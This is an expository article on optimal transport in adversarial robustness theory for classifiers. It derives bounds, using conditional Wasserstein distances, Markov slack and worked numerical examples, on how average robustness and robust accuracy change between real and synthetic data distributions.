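# Optimal transport between class-conditional distributions in adversarial robustness theory

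## Background: attacks on classifiers, transport plans and distances between distributions

Optimal transport is the mathematical study of the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. A classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs such as photographs, is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right label after somebody slightly alters the input to fool it. Optimal transport applies to these attacks because an attack rearranges the distribution of inputs the classifier would ordinarily receive, shifting each part of it a short way. Distances between distributions therefore limit how robust any classifier can be on a given problem, and how much a classifier's robustness can change from one data distribution to another.

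Attacks of this kind work on physical objects as well as image files. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) mention stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses designed to evade face recognition, and voice commands that no human can hear. They also group jailbreaks of large language models with these attacks.

### Labelled data and the attacker

A labelled distribution D gives the probability of drawing an input x together with its label y. It consists of the proportion of each label and, for each label y, a class-conditional distribution D|y, which is the distribution of the inputs with that label. For example, in a collection of cat and dog photographs, D|cat is the distribution of the cat photographs. A classifier h assigns one label to every possible input, including inputs that D would never produce.

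The perturbation metric d measures the distance between an input and its altered version. For images, common choices are the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance) and the Euclidean distance over all pixel values (ℓ2). The attack budget ε is the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input. The theory considers a strong attacker. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, assumes that the attacker knows both the classifier and the label of each input. Given x and y, the attacker looks for a point x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ y.

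For that last condition, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that the literature variously compares h(x′) with the classifier's output h(x), the true label of x, or the true label of x′. All three comparisons agree when the classifier is right at x and the small move leaves the true label unchanged, as it normally does when a few pixels in a picture of a cat change. Otherwise they can disagree, and Diochnos and colleagues prefer the true label of x′ because only that comparison guarantees that the classifier is wrong at x′.

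The transport results described here compare h(x′) with the label of the original x. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out that even a classifier that is perfect on clean data can therefore make errors under attack. If two inputs of different classes lie close enough together, the attacker can move both to the same point, and the classifier will get one of them wrong because it assigns that point only one label. Such inputs form an indistinguishable pair. With two classes, a classifier can make no errors under attack only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

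### Average robustness and robust error

One way to score a classifier is by how far, on average, the attacker would have to move an input. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, define the average robustness of h on D as

Rob(h, D) = E[ inf { d(x, x′) : h(x′) ≠ y } ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The infimum, written inf, is a minimum that need not be reached. Here it is the distance from x to the nearest point that h labels as something other than y. An input that h already mislabels contributes zero to the average. If a classifier labels every input "cat", this distance is infinite for every cat, and so is the average robustness. The definition is therefore useful only for classifiers that give at least two different labels.

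Robust error starts from a fixed budget instead. It is the share of inputs that an attacker with budget ε can get misclassified:

robust error of h at ε = Pr[ some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε has h(x′) ≠ y ].

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary error rate. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

Both measures resemble earlier ones. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines "astuteness" as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and continues to label the same way under every perturbation smaller than a radius r.

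Average robustness and robust accuracy can rank classifiers differently. For example, suppose two equally likely inputs of the same class lie at 0 and 2 on a line. Classifier A errs at or below −1 and at or above 3, so each input is at distance 1 from the nearest error. Classifier B errs at or above 2, so the input at 0 is at distance 2 from the nearest error and the input at 2 is at distance 0. Average robustness is 1 for both classifiers. Robust accuracy is 100% for A and 50% for B at ε = 0.5, but 0% for A and 50% for B at ε = 1.5.

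The reason is that average robustness equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε. A's curve stays at 100% until ε = 1 and then drops to zero, while B's stays at 50% until ε = 2, so the curves have equal areas but different heights. A bound on average robustness therefore constrains the area but still lets robust accuracy vary widely at any particular ε. This matters in practice because Sehwag and colleagues prove their main theorem for average robustness but report their main experimental gains in robust accuracy.

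The probability above that defines robust error may be undefined, because the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach an error may not be Borel measurable, even when the set of errors is. Pydi and Jog fix the definition by admitting a larger family of measurable sets. The problem does not arise when the region that h assigns to a label is open or closed.

### Transport plans, costs and distances

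Let P and Q be two distributions over inputs. A transport plan, or coupling, between them is a joint distribution π over pairs (x, x′) in which x has distribution P and x′ has distribution Q. It specifies how much of the mass at x goes to x′ and may split the mass at one point among several destinations. A plan always exists, since one can draw x and x′ independently.

Now fix a cost c(x, x′) for moving a unit of mass from x to x′. The transport cost between P and Q is the lowest average cost of any plan:

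C(P, Q) = inf over plans π of E[ c(x, x′) ], with (x, x′) drawn from π.

Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that some plan attains this infimum whenever the cost is non-negative and lower semicontinuous. All the costs below meet this mild condition.

Taking the perturbation metric d as the cost gives the Wasserstein-1 distance, W1. It is the smallest mean distance between paired points over all plans from P to Q, and it is finite when both distributions have a finite mean distance to some fixed point. W1 obeys the triangle inequality, W1(P, R) ≤ W1(P, Q) + W1(Q, R). To prove this, we draw y from Q, then draw x from a best plan from P to Q and z from a best plan from Q to R, each given y. The pairs (x, z) form a plan from P to R, a construction Peyré calls gluing. Since d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) for every triple, averaging over the triples gives the inequality.

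The W∞ distance uses the largest distance moved instead of the mean. It is the smallest r for which some transport plan pairs each x with an x′ at most r away, except for pairs of total probability zero. Pydi and Jog use it because W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε exactly when an attacker can turn P into Q without moving any mass further than ε. For a finite data set, Peyré proves that the worst average loss over all distributions within W∞ distance ε of the data equals the average of each point's own worst loss within ε, provided that the loss is upper semicontinuous and the balls around the points are compact. Under these conditions, attacking inputs one at a time can raise the average loss as much as attacking the whole distribution. A bound on W1 lets some of the mass move much further. Moving 1% of the mass by a distance of 10 gives a W1 distance of at most 0.1, while W∞ can be as large as 10.

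Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that it is also a transport cost, with the cost of moving from x to x′ equal to 0 if x = x′ and 1 otherwise. For distributions on finitely many points, *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) explains that the best plan must leave the smaller of the two masses in place at each point and move only the surplus. It doesn't matter where the surplus goes, because the cost is the same at any distance.

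We can compare the three distances on a small example. Let P put mass 1/3 on each of the points 0, 1 and 2, and let Q put mass 1/3 on each of 1, 2 and 6. There are six ways to pair the points of P one to one with those of Q.

| 0 goes to | 1 goes to | 2 goes to | Mean distance | Largest distance | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 of 3 |
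| 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 | 6 | 3 of 3 |

The smallest entry in each of the last three columns gives W1 = 2, W∞ = 4 and total variation 1/3. Plans that split mass cannot do better here because, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) states, some one-to-one pairing always attains the lowest transport cost between equal numbers of equally weighted points. The same result applies to W∞ if each move longer than r has cost 1 and every other move has cost 0, since W∞ is at most r exactly when the lowest total cost is zero.

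Four pairings in the table attain W1. One of them matches the points in order from left to right, and Peyré proves that on a line this pairing is optimal for every cost that is a convex function of the displacement. No pairing in the table attains both W∞ and total variation, because leaving the mass at 1 and 2 in place, as total variation requires, means moving the mass at 0 to 6. A plan that is best for one distance can be poor for another, so each robustness bound needs the plan that is optimal for its own cost.

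### Kantorovich duality

Any single plan shows that the transport cost is no higher than some number. To show that it is no lower, one would have to rule out every other plan, and Kantorovich duality offers a way round this. Imagine a trader who buys goods at x for a price f(x) and sells them at x′ for a price g(x′), with prices such that the gain on a trip never exceeds the cost of the trip. Duality is the theorem that the largest total gain under such prices equals the lowest transport cost:

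C(P, Q) = sup { E_Q[g] − E_P[f] : g(x′) − f(x) ≤ c(x, x′) for all x and x′ }.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. Under any plan, the average of g(x′) − f(x) is E_Q[g] − E_P[f], which is at most the plan's average cost because g(x′) − f(x) never exceeds the cost of moving x to x′. The main content of the theorem is that the supremum of E_Q[g] − E_P[f] over all such f and g equals the infimum of the average cost over all plans.

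In the example above, the prices f(x) = g(x) = x satisfy the rule for the cost |x − x′|. The mean of Q is 3 and the mean of P is 1, which shows that W1 is at least 2 without listing any pairings. For total variation, let f and g equal 1 at 6 and 0 everywhere else. The gain is 1/3 − 0, which again matches the table.

That second pair of functions is a yes-or-no test of whether the point lies at 6. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, observe that for total variation it is enough to search over functions of this kind, and that when P and Q are equally likely, the best of them is an optimal test for telling P from Q. Here the test assigns a point to Q if it lies at 6 and to P otherwise. It classifies all of P and a third of Q correctly, for an overall accuracy of 2/3, and no classifier does better. The dual functions therefore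 represent classifiers, and with a suitable transport cost they still do when there is an attacker.

### Which distributions to pair

Robustness theory applies these tools to three pairs of distributions. Sehwag and colleagues compare one such pair, the real inputs with a given label and the synthetic inputs that a generative model produces for that label. They average the W1 distances between the two over all labels to get the conditional Wasserstein distance, which bounds how much a classifier's average robustness can differ between the real and the synthetic data.

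Pydi and Jog pair clean inputs with attacked inputs of the same label and require the W∞ distance between the clean and attacked distributions to be at most ε for each label. Kim and Kwon express the same constraint as a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer moves or any change of label. The attacker must therefore move each class separately and cannot change the proportion of inputs in each class. Pairing real inputs with synthetic ones and pairing clean inputs with attacked ones are both cases of same-label transport, which uses a separate plan for each label.

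Bhagoji and colleagues study between-class transport, which pairs the inputs of one class with those of another class in the same data distribution. A pair has cost 0 if the attacker can make its two inputs indistinguishable and cost 1 otherwise. The cost of the optimal plan determines the optimal robust error, the lowest that any measurable classifier can reach. A short distance between real and synthetic cats means that robustness carries over, but a low cost between cats and dogs means that the attacker can make many of them look alike, which raises the optimal robust error.

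## Comparing one classifier's average robustness on two data distributions

A classifier trained on synthetic images may be more or less robust on real ones. Same-label transport limits the difference, and the limit depends only on the two distributions of images. Let D and S be two labelled distributions, for example of real and synthetic images. The conditional Wasserstein distance between them, which averages W1 over the labels, is

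cwd(D, S) = E[ W1(D|y, S|y) ], with the label y drawn from D.

Sehwag and colleagues prove that if every label has the same share in D as in S, then every classifier h satisfies

|Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, S)| ≤ cwd(D, S).

Both sides of the inequality are distances in the perturbation metric d. If h has average robustness 3 on S and the conditional Wasserstein distance is 1, then its average robustness on D lies between 2 and 4. If the conditional Wasserstein distance is instead 3 or more, the theorem gives no useful lower limit, since average robustness cannot be negative.

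The right-hand side does not depend on h, so a single calculation covers every classifier. If one classifier beats another on S by more than twice cwd(D, S), it also wins on D, because neither classifier's score can differ between S and D by more than cwd(D, S).

### The proof

Fix a label y. Call a point x′ an error for y if h(x′) ≠ y, and write r_y(x) for the distance from x to the nearest error:

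r_y(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : h(x′) ≠ y }.

Average robustness is the mean of r_y(x) over labelled inputs. Now take any two inputs x and z and any error x′ for y. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′).

The left side is at least r_y(x), whichever error we picked. On the right, we can choose errors whose distance from z comes as close as we like to r_y(z). Therefore

r_y(x) ≤ d(x, z) + r_y(z).

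An attacker who starts at x can go to z first and then to an error near z, so the distance from x to its nearest error is at most the length of that route.

Next, take any transport plan π that pairs inputs x from D|y with inputs z from S|y, and average the inequality over the pairs. Since x has distribution D|y and z has distribution S|y, this gives

E[r_y(x)] ≤ E[d(x, z)] + E[r_y(z)].

Only the middle term depends on how π pairs the inputs. The inequality holds for every plan, so it still holds when the infimum over plans, W1(D|y, S|y), replaces the middle term. Finally, average over the labels. Because D and S have the same label shares, the outer terms become Rob(h, D) and Rob(h, S), and the middle term becomes cwd(D, S):

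Rob(h, D) ≤ Rob(h, S) + cwd(D, S).

Exchanging D and S gives the inequality in the other direction, since d is symmetric, and the two together are the theorem.

The infimum is taken only after averaging, so any transport plan gives a valid bound and the infimum gives the tightest one. In the example from the background section, P had equal masses at 0, 1 and 2, and Q had equal masses at 1, 2 and 6. Suppose both are distributions of the same class, and the classifier errs on that class at 10 and above. The mean distance to the nearest error is 9 under P and 7 under Q. Four of the six one-to-one pairings have mean distance 2, which is exactly the change in average robustness. The other two have mean distance 2.67 and give a weaker but valid bound.

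Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, write the Wasserstein distance between distributions on m and n points as a linear program, with one non-negative variable for the mass sent from each of the m points to each of the n points. The constraints fix the total mass that leaves or reaches each point. Any solution that meets the constraints is a transport plan, so a solver that stops early with such a solution still gives an upper bound on the change in robustness. Kantorovich dual potentials don't have this property, because they may give a value below the minimum transport cost, which can be too small to bound the change.

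Neither infimum has to be a minimum. For example, if a classifier errs only at points greater than 0, the input −1 is at distance 1 from the errors but has no nearest error. The proof needs neither a nearest error nor an optimal plan. Sehwag and colleagues start their short proof from the optimal plan for each label, which exists for the usual metrics, but a sequence of plans with costs approaching the infimum would also work.

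The inequality for r_y also implies that r_y(x) and r_y(z) differ by at most d(x, z), so r_y is continuous whenever it is finite. Its average is therefore well defined even if h assigns labels on very irregular sets, for which robust error can be undefined.

### The argument through adversarial examples

Sehwag and colleagues introduce the theorem with a longer argument. They take each labelled input from D, replace it with its nearest error and keep the label. The result is a distribution D_adv of adversarial examples, all of which h gets wrong. They then show that

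Rob(h, D) = cwd(D, D_adv).

One transport plan from D to D_adv sends each input to its nearest error, and the plan's mean distance is Rob(h, D). No same-label plan has a smaller mean distance, because every such plan pairs an input of label y with some error for y, which is at least as far away as the nearest one.

The points of D_adv are also errors for the inputs of S that carry the same labels. Moving S to D_adv therefore costs at least Rob(h, S), and the triangle inequality for the conditional Wasserstein distance completes the argument:

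Rob(h, S) ≤ cwd(S, D_adv) ≤ cwd(S, D) + cwd(D, D_adv) = cwd(S, D) + Rob(h, D).

This proof requires more than the direct one. Each input must have a nearest error or, as Sehwag and colleagues allow in a footnote, an error at a distance arbitrarily close to the infimum. The choice of errors must also be measurable. Finally, the triangle inequality must hold between whole distributions, which requires gluing transport plans together, whereas the direct proof applies it only to three points at a time.

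The longer argument lets us interpret average robustness as a transport cost, the smallest mean distance the data must move, with labels fixed, to make h wrong everywhere. Other work limits the mean distance an attacker can move the data. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that training against such an attacker amounts to optimizing the conditional value-at-risk of the distance to misclassification, an average over the worst cases, here the inputs nearest to an error.

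*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes this attacker's problem, for a finite data set, as a fractional knapsack problem. The best strategy is to move the inputs closest to an error first. Suppose two equally likely inputs lie at distances 1 and 3 from their nearest errors. A mean distance of 0.5 is enough to make half of the mass misclassified, and 1.25 is enough for three quarters. Misclassifying everything takes a mean distance of 2, which is the average robustness.

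### Why each label needs its own plan

A comparison of a classifier's average robustness on D and S must account for labels as well as inputs, as a two-point example shows. In D, class + is at −1 and class − is at +1, each with probability 1/2. In S, the classes are swapped, with + at +1 and − at −1. The inputs have the same distribution in D and S, so the W1 distance between the input distributions is 0, even though each point has a different label in S.

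Let h label negative numbers + and all other numbers −. On D, h is always right and each input is at distance 1 from the nearest error, so the average robustness is 1. On S, h is always wrong, so the average robustness is 0. A distance of 0 cannot bound this change of 1. Same-label plans must move class + from −1 to +1 and class − from +1 to −1, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is 2, and the theorem holds.

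The proof fails for plans that pair inputs with different labels, because r_y measures the distance to an error for one label. If a plan pairs an input x of class + with an input z of class −, averaging gives a term with the distance from z to an error for +, while the average robustness on S uses the distance from z to an error for −. These two distances have no fixed relation.

The problem remains if the label is treated as another coordinate that can be changed at a finite cost. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with labels 0 and 1. One distribution puts half of its mass at input 0 with label 0 and half at input n with label 1. The other has the same inputs with the labels exchanged. If changing a label costs 1, the optimal plan relabels everything and leaves the inputs in place,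 at a cost of 1 however large n is. If labels are fixed, the cost is n. A classifier that switches from label 0 to label 1 at n/2 has average robustness n/2 on the first distribution and 0 on the second, so for n greater than 2 the distance that allows relabeling is too small to bound the difference in robustness. The paper uses the example to correct an earlier claim that the two distances are always equal. In general, the distance between the joint distributions is less than or equal to the conditional distance, which keeps labels fixed.

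Le and colleagues make the cost of changing a label infinite, which has the same effect as forbidding it. Chemseddine and colleagues prove that the cost of the best plan under this restriction equals the average, over labels, of the costs of the separate best plans, and that combining those plans produces it. They also show that the resulting distance is a metric on distributions with the same label shares. Separate plans are also easier to compute. With ten labels and 1,000 points per label in each data set, ten separate linear programs have 10 million unknowns in total, whereas a single program has 100 million.

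Duality gives another way to see the theorem. On compact sets, Chemseddine and colleagues show that the conditional Wasserstein distance equals

sup { E_D[f(y, x)] − E_S[f(y, x)] },

where f ranges over bounded, upper semicontinuous functions that change by at most the distance between any two inputs with the same label. There is no limit on how much f may jump from one label to another. The distance to the nearest error, r_y(x), is one such function, so the theorem follows at once.

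This form also explains why the bound is often loose. Some functions of this kind come arbitrarily close to the supremum, but a particular classifier's distance-to-error function may fall far below it. Suppose the masses are again at 0, 1 and 2 and at 1, 2 and 6, and the classifier errs at or below −2 as well as at or above 10. The mean distance to the nearest error is 3 for the first distribution and 3.67 for the second, so it changes by only 0.67, while the W1 distance is 2. The mass that moves from 2 to 6 travels farthest, but its distance to the nearest error stays at 4 because it moves away from one error region and towards the other.

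### Costs that violate the triangle inequality

The theorem fails for squared distance, a popular transport cost, because squared distance is not a metric. Suppose a classifier misclassifies inputs of some class at 0 and below, and all inputs of that class lie at 3 in D and at 2 in S. In squared distance, the nearest error is 9 away from the inputs in D and 4 away from those in S, a difference of 5. But the transport cost of moving the inputs from 3 to 2 is only 1. The theorem's proof uses the triangle inequality, which fails here because 9 > 1 + 4.

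Multiplying the transport cost by a constant doesn't repair the theorem either. When the inputs are at t + 1 and t, the transport cost is still 1, but the change is 2t + 1, which grows without limit as t grows.

A weaker bound survives if the triangle inequality holds up to a constant. Suppose that a cost c satisfies c(x, x′) ≤ K·(c(x, z) + c(z, x′)) for all triples. Repeating the proof with this inequality gives

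Rob(h, D) ≤ K·(Rob(h, S) + cwd(D, S)),

where c replaces d in all three quantities. As *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Individually Fair Clustering* (2021) shows, the p-th power of a metric satisfies the relaxed inequality with K = 2^(p−1), so K is 2 for squared distance. In the example, the bound reads 9 ≤ 2·(4 + 1) = 10.

The trouble with this bound is that the factor K multiplies the robustness as well as the transport cost. Even when D and S are identical, it allows average robustness to double from one to the other. We can do better with a weighted inequality from the same work. For squared distance and any λ > 0, it is

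d(x, x′)² ≤ (1 + λ)·d(z, x′)² + (1 + 1/λ)·d(x, z)².

Averaging as before gives Rob(h, D) ≤ (1 + λ)·Rob(h, S) + (1 + 1/λ)·cwd(D, S). The best choice is λ = √(cwd(D, S) / Rob(h, S)), which turns the right side into a perfect square. Taking roots,

√Rob(h, D) ≤ √Rob(h, S) + √cwd(D, S).

For the inputs at 3 and 2, this inequality becomes 3 ≤ 2 + 1, which holds with equality. We can therefore use squared costs if we compare the square roots.

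The issue comes up with measures of how different two images look to people. One of these, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network computes from each image. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives its formula as a weighted sum of squared feature differences, so the bound for square roots applies as long as the weights are non-negative. However, taking a square root does not always produce a metric. The structural similarity index, SSIM, combines comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure. According to *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021), SSIM violates the triangle inequality, and √(1 − SSIM) is not a metric either. SSIM is the product of two terms, S1 and S2, for which √(1 − S1) and √(1 − S2) are metrics. Either of these metrics, or their sum, would satisfy the theorem's condition.

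For some costs, no constant K exists. One example is the cost that is 0 for moves of at most ε and 1 for longer moves. With this cost, average robustness equals the share of inputs with no error within ε, which is robust accuracy at budget ε. Moving from 0 to ε and from ε to 2ε costs 0 each time, but moving directly from 0 to 2ε costs 1. No multiple of 0 + 0 reaches 1, so robust accuracy at a fixed budget needs a different argument.

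### Unequal label shares and infinite distances

The theorem requires equal label shares because a classifier may be more robust on one class than on another. Suppose cats lie at mean distance 3 from the nearest error and dogs at mean distance 1. If D is half cats and S is 90% cats, with dogs making up the rest of each, then average robustness is 2 on D and 2.8 on S. This difference arises even though the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0 when D and S have identical class-conditional distributions.

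To find the missing term, let p_y and q_y be the shares of label y in D and S, and assume that all of them are positive. Let A_y and B_y be the mean distances from inputs with label y to the nearest error, in D and S respectively. Then

Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, S) = Σ p_y·(A_y − B_y) + Σ (p_y − q_y)·B_y.

By the proof above, the sum of p_y·(A_y − B_y) is at most cwd(D, S) in size. The remaining sum comes from the change in label shares. Let T be the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. Going from one set to the other moves a total share of T from some labels to others, and each unit of share moved changes the sum by at most the gap between the largest and smallest B_y. This gives

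|Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, S)| ≤ cwd(D, S) + T·(max B_y − min B_y).

In the example, T is 0.4 and the gap is 2, so the extra term is 0.8, which equals the observed change. Unlike the conditional Wasserstein distance, this term depends on the classifier. The simplest way to remove it is to reweight the inputs in S until the label shares match those in D, which leaves every class-conditional distribution unchanged. If label changes are instead given an infinite cost, as in Le and colleagues, the distance between distributions with unequal label shares is infinite because some mass has to change its label, and the bound becomes trivial.

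Another exception is a classifier that gives every possible input the same label. If both distributions contain that label, both average robustness values are infinite and their difference is undefined. Correctly classifying every input of one class in the data does not cause this problem, since the classifier may still make errors for that class elsewhere in the input space. Every other classifier has finite average robustness on any distribution with a finite mean distance to a fixed point.

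We can also include constant classifiers by capping distances at some number M. The smaller of d and M is also a metric, and if we assign distance M to any input with no error at all, average robustness is finite for every classifier. The same proof then works. For images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, we can set M to the largest possible distance between two images, which doesn't change the average robustness of any non-constant classifier.

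### Mixing real data with synthetic data

People who train on synthetic data often add some real data to it. Let the mixture contain a share p of D and a share 1 − p of S. Sehwag and colleagues prove that the bound shrinks in proportion to the synthetic share:

|Rob(h, pD + (1 − p)S) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ (1 − p)·cwd(D, S).

For each label y, the proof builds a plan that leaves a share p of the mass in place and moves the rest along the optimal plan from D|y to S|y. Unmoved mass adds nothing to the transport cost, so the plan's cost is 1 − p times that of moving all the mass. Equal label shares matter here too, because they ensure that each class contains real and synthetic inputs in the same proportions as the whole mixture.

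An even shorter derivation uses the fact that average robustness is a mean over inputs, so on the mixture it equals p·Rob(h, D) + (1 − p)·Rob(h, S). This differs from Rob(h, D) by 1 − p times the difference between Rob(h, S) and Rob(h, D). Mixing in real data shrinks the actual change and the bound by the same factor, so the bound is as tight as before, relative to that change.

Sehwag and colleagues point out that p is usually very small because synthetic inputs tend to far outnumber real ones, so adding the real data hardly affects the bound. With 50,000 real images and 10 million synthetic ones, all weighted equally, p is about 0.005 and the bound falls by half a percent. If training weights the real images more heavily, as Sehwag and colleagues' own objective does, p is the total weight of the real data.

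### How tight the bound is

No smaller bound could hold for every pair of distributions. Sehwag and colleagues show this for metrics in which moving a fraction of the way along a straight line covers the same fraction of its length, as is true of the Euclidean distance and every other norm. Given any distribution D, any classifier h and any number s up to Rob(h, D), they construct a distribution S for which

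Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, S) = cwd(D, S) = s.

The construction moves every input a fraction α = s / Rob(h, D) of the way towards its nearest error and keeps its label. An input at distance r from this error is now at distance (1 − α)·r. No other error can be closer to the new position, because it would then have been closer than r to the old one. Average robustness therefore falls by α·Rob(h, D), which is s. These moves form a transport plan with mean distance s, so the conditional Wasserstein distance is at most s. By the theorem it is also at least s, so it equals s.

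The result covers falls in robustness but not rises. Suppose a class's inputs all lie at 0, and a classifier misclassifies inputs from that class at or below −1 and at or above 1. No point between the two error regions is farther from them than 0, so moving the inputs a short distance in any direction makes the classifier less robust on them. Average robustness therefore cannot rise by s when s is small. Falls matter more to somebody who trains on synthetic data and worries about real data. For any synthetic distribution and any classifier, there is a possible real distribution at distance s on which average robustness is lower by s.

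However, that worst-case distribution depends on the classifier, and for a given pair of distributions, possibly no classifier reaches the bound. In the example with swapped classes at −1 and +1, the bound is 2, but average robustness changes by at most 1 for any non-constant classifier on the line. A classifier that is correct on D must switch from + to − somewhere between the two inputs, so their distances to the nearest errors add up to at most 2, and its average robustness is at most 1 on D and 0 on S. If a classifier gives both points the same label, one class contributes 0 to the average on both distributions. The distance for the other class changes by at most 2, so the average again changes by at most 1. If −1 and +1 were the only possible inputs, a classifier that is correct on D would reach the bound, with average robustness 2 on D and 0 on S.

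Sehwag and colleagues also consider learning algorithms, which produce a classifier from samples of one distribution. Some algorithm might produce classifiers whose robustness changes much less, on average, than the conditional Wasserstein distance allows, for any two distributions. Sehwag and colleagues leave finding such an algorithm as an open question.

They also checked the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each with a 128-dimensional normal distribution. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to be robust on this data, then created other distributions by perturbing the mean and covariance of every class. For each new distribution, they compared the change in the network's average robustness with its distance from the original distribution.

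There is no general closed formula for W1 between normal distributions, so they used the Wasserstein-2 distance, W2, which is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance over all plans. For normal distributions with means m and m′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, and with Euclidean distance between points,

W2² = ‖m − m′‖² + tr( Σ + Σ′ − 2·(Σ^½ Σ′ Σ^½)^½ ).

The mean of a set of distances never exceeds their root mean square, so W1 ≤ W2. Averaging W2 over the classes therefore also gives a valid bound, though it may be looser than the theorem's. Averaging W2² would not, because if every input moves by 0.1, average robustness can change by 0.1, but W2² is only 0.01.

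How much W2 exceeds W1 depends on the perturbation. If only the means change, the two are equal. Stretching a standard normal distribution by the same factor in all 128 dimensions makes W2 only about 0.2% larger than W1, because nearly all points lie at a similar distance from the mean and so move by similar amounts. Stretching it in a single dimension makes W2 about 25% larger.

In the experiment, the changes in average robustness stayed below the W2 bound. The theorem is already proven, so this result mainly illustrates how the bound behaves for a trained network. Average robustness is harder to measure here than W2 is to compute. Le and colleagues note that exact distances to misclassification can be difficult to compute for nonlinear classifiers. If an attack finds a misclassified input at distance 2, the nearest one is at most 2 away but may be closer, so measured distances tend to be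 too large. The excess may differ between the two distributions, which can make the measured change in robustness larger or smaller than the true change.

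## Comparing robust accuracy at a fixed attack budget

Published robustness tests usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier gets right under attack, at one budget. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a common budget is a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The theorem that bounds changes in average robustness does not bound changes in robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Suppose every input in S is 0.51 away from its nearest error and every input in D is 0.49 away. The conditional Wasserstein distance can be as small as 0.02, yet robust accuracy at 0.5 is 100% on S and 0% on D. We can still get a guarantee for D by testing the classifier on S at a larger budget.

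### Adding slack to the budget

Write acc(h, D, ε) for the robust accuracy of h on D at budget ε, and let D and S have the same label shares. Take any same-label plan that pairs inputs x from D with inputs z from S, and choose a slack δ ≥ 0. Now consider a pair at most δ apart, and suppose that h gives the right label to every point within ε + δ of z. By the triangle inequality, every point within ε of x is within ε + δ of z, so h is also right everywhere within ε of x. An attack on x can therefore succeed only if the larger attack on z succeeds or the pair is more than δ apart. Taking probabilities,

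acc(h, D, ε) ≥ acc(h, S, ε + δ) − Pr[ d(x, z) > δ ].

This holds for every classifier and every same-label plan. To bring in the conditional Wasserstein distance, we use the plan with the smallest mean distance for each label. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m exceeds δ with probability at most m/δ, so

acc(h, D, ε) ≥ acc(h, S, ε + δ) − cwd(D, S)/δ.

If the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0.05 and the budget and slack are both 0.5, the last term is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A classifier with 70% robust accuracy on S at budget 1 therefore has at least 60% on D at budget 0.5. Exchanging D and S gives an upper limit, which is that robust accuracy on D at budget 0.5 is at most 10 percentage points above the classifier's ordinary accuracy on S.

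Robust accuracy can drop by the full 10 points. Suppose S puts all the mass of one class at 0, and h misclassifies that class at every point above 1. D is the same as S, except that 10% of the mass is moved to a point just above 0.5, so the mean distance moved is just above 0.05. Robust accuracy is 100% on S at budget 1, but 90% on D at budget 0.5.

The slack is also necessary for trained networks. Le and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the largest change to any pixel value. They searched for distributions at a mean distance of at most 8/255 from the test images, with all labels unchanged. On one such distribution, the network's ordinary accuracy was 12.89%, compared with 84.59% on the test images. When every image had its own limit of 8/255, the strongest attack in the comparison left accuracy at 55.54%. A limit on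 the mean is much weaker because it lets the attacker move some images a long way and leave others in place. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that such an attacker can skip images that the network already gets wrong and use the distance on the rest.

Randomizing the input can also prevent these collapses. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) proves lower bounds on accuracy for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original, but only for models that randomly transform the input before classifying it. With suitable noise, the probability of a correct answer changes gradually as the input changes, so a small shift cannot reduce it from 1 to 0.

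### Choosing the slack

A larger δ shrinks the Markov term but requires the classifier to withstand stronger attacks on S. The best δ depends on how fast robust accuracy on S falls as the budget grows. Suppose this accuracy is 90% with no attack and falls linearly by 30 points per unit of budget. With a conditional Wasserstein distance of 0.05 and a budget of 0.5 on D, the bound gives the following limits.

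| Slack δ | Accuracy on S at 0.5 + δ | Markov term | Lower limit on D at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 50 points | 22% |
| 0.25 | 67.5% | 20 points | 47.5% |
| 0.41 | 62.7% | 12.2 points | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10 points | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 5 points | 40% |

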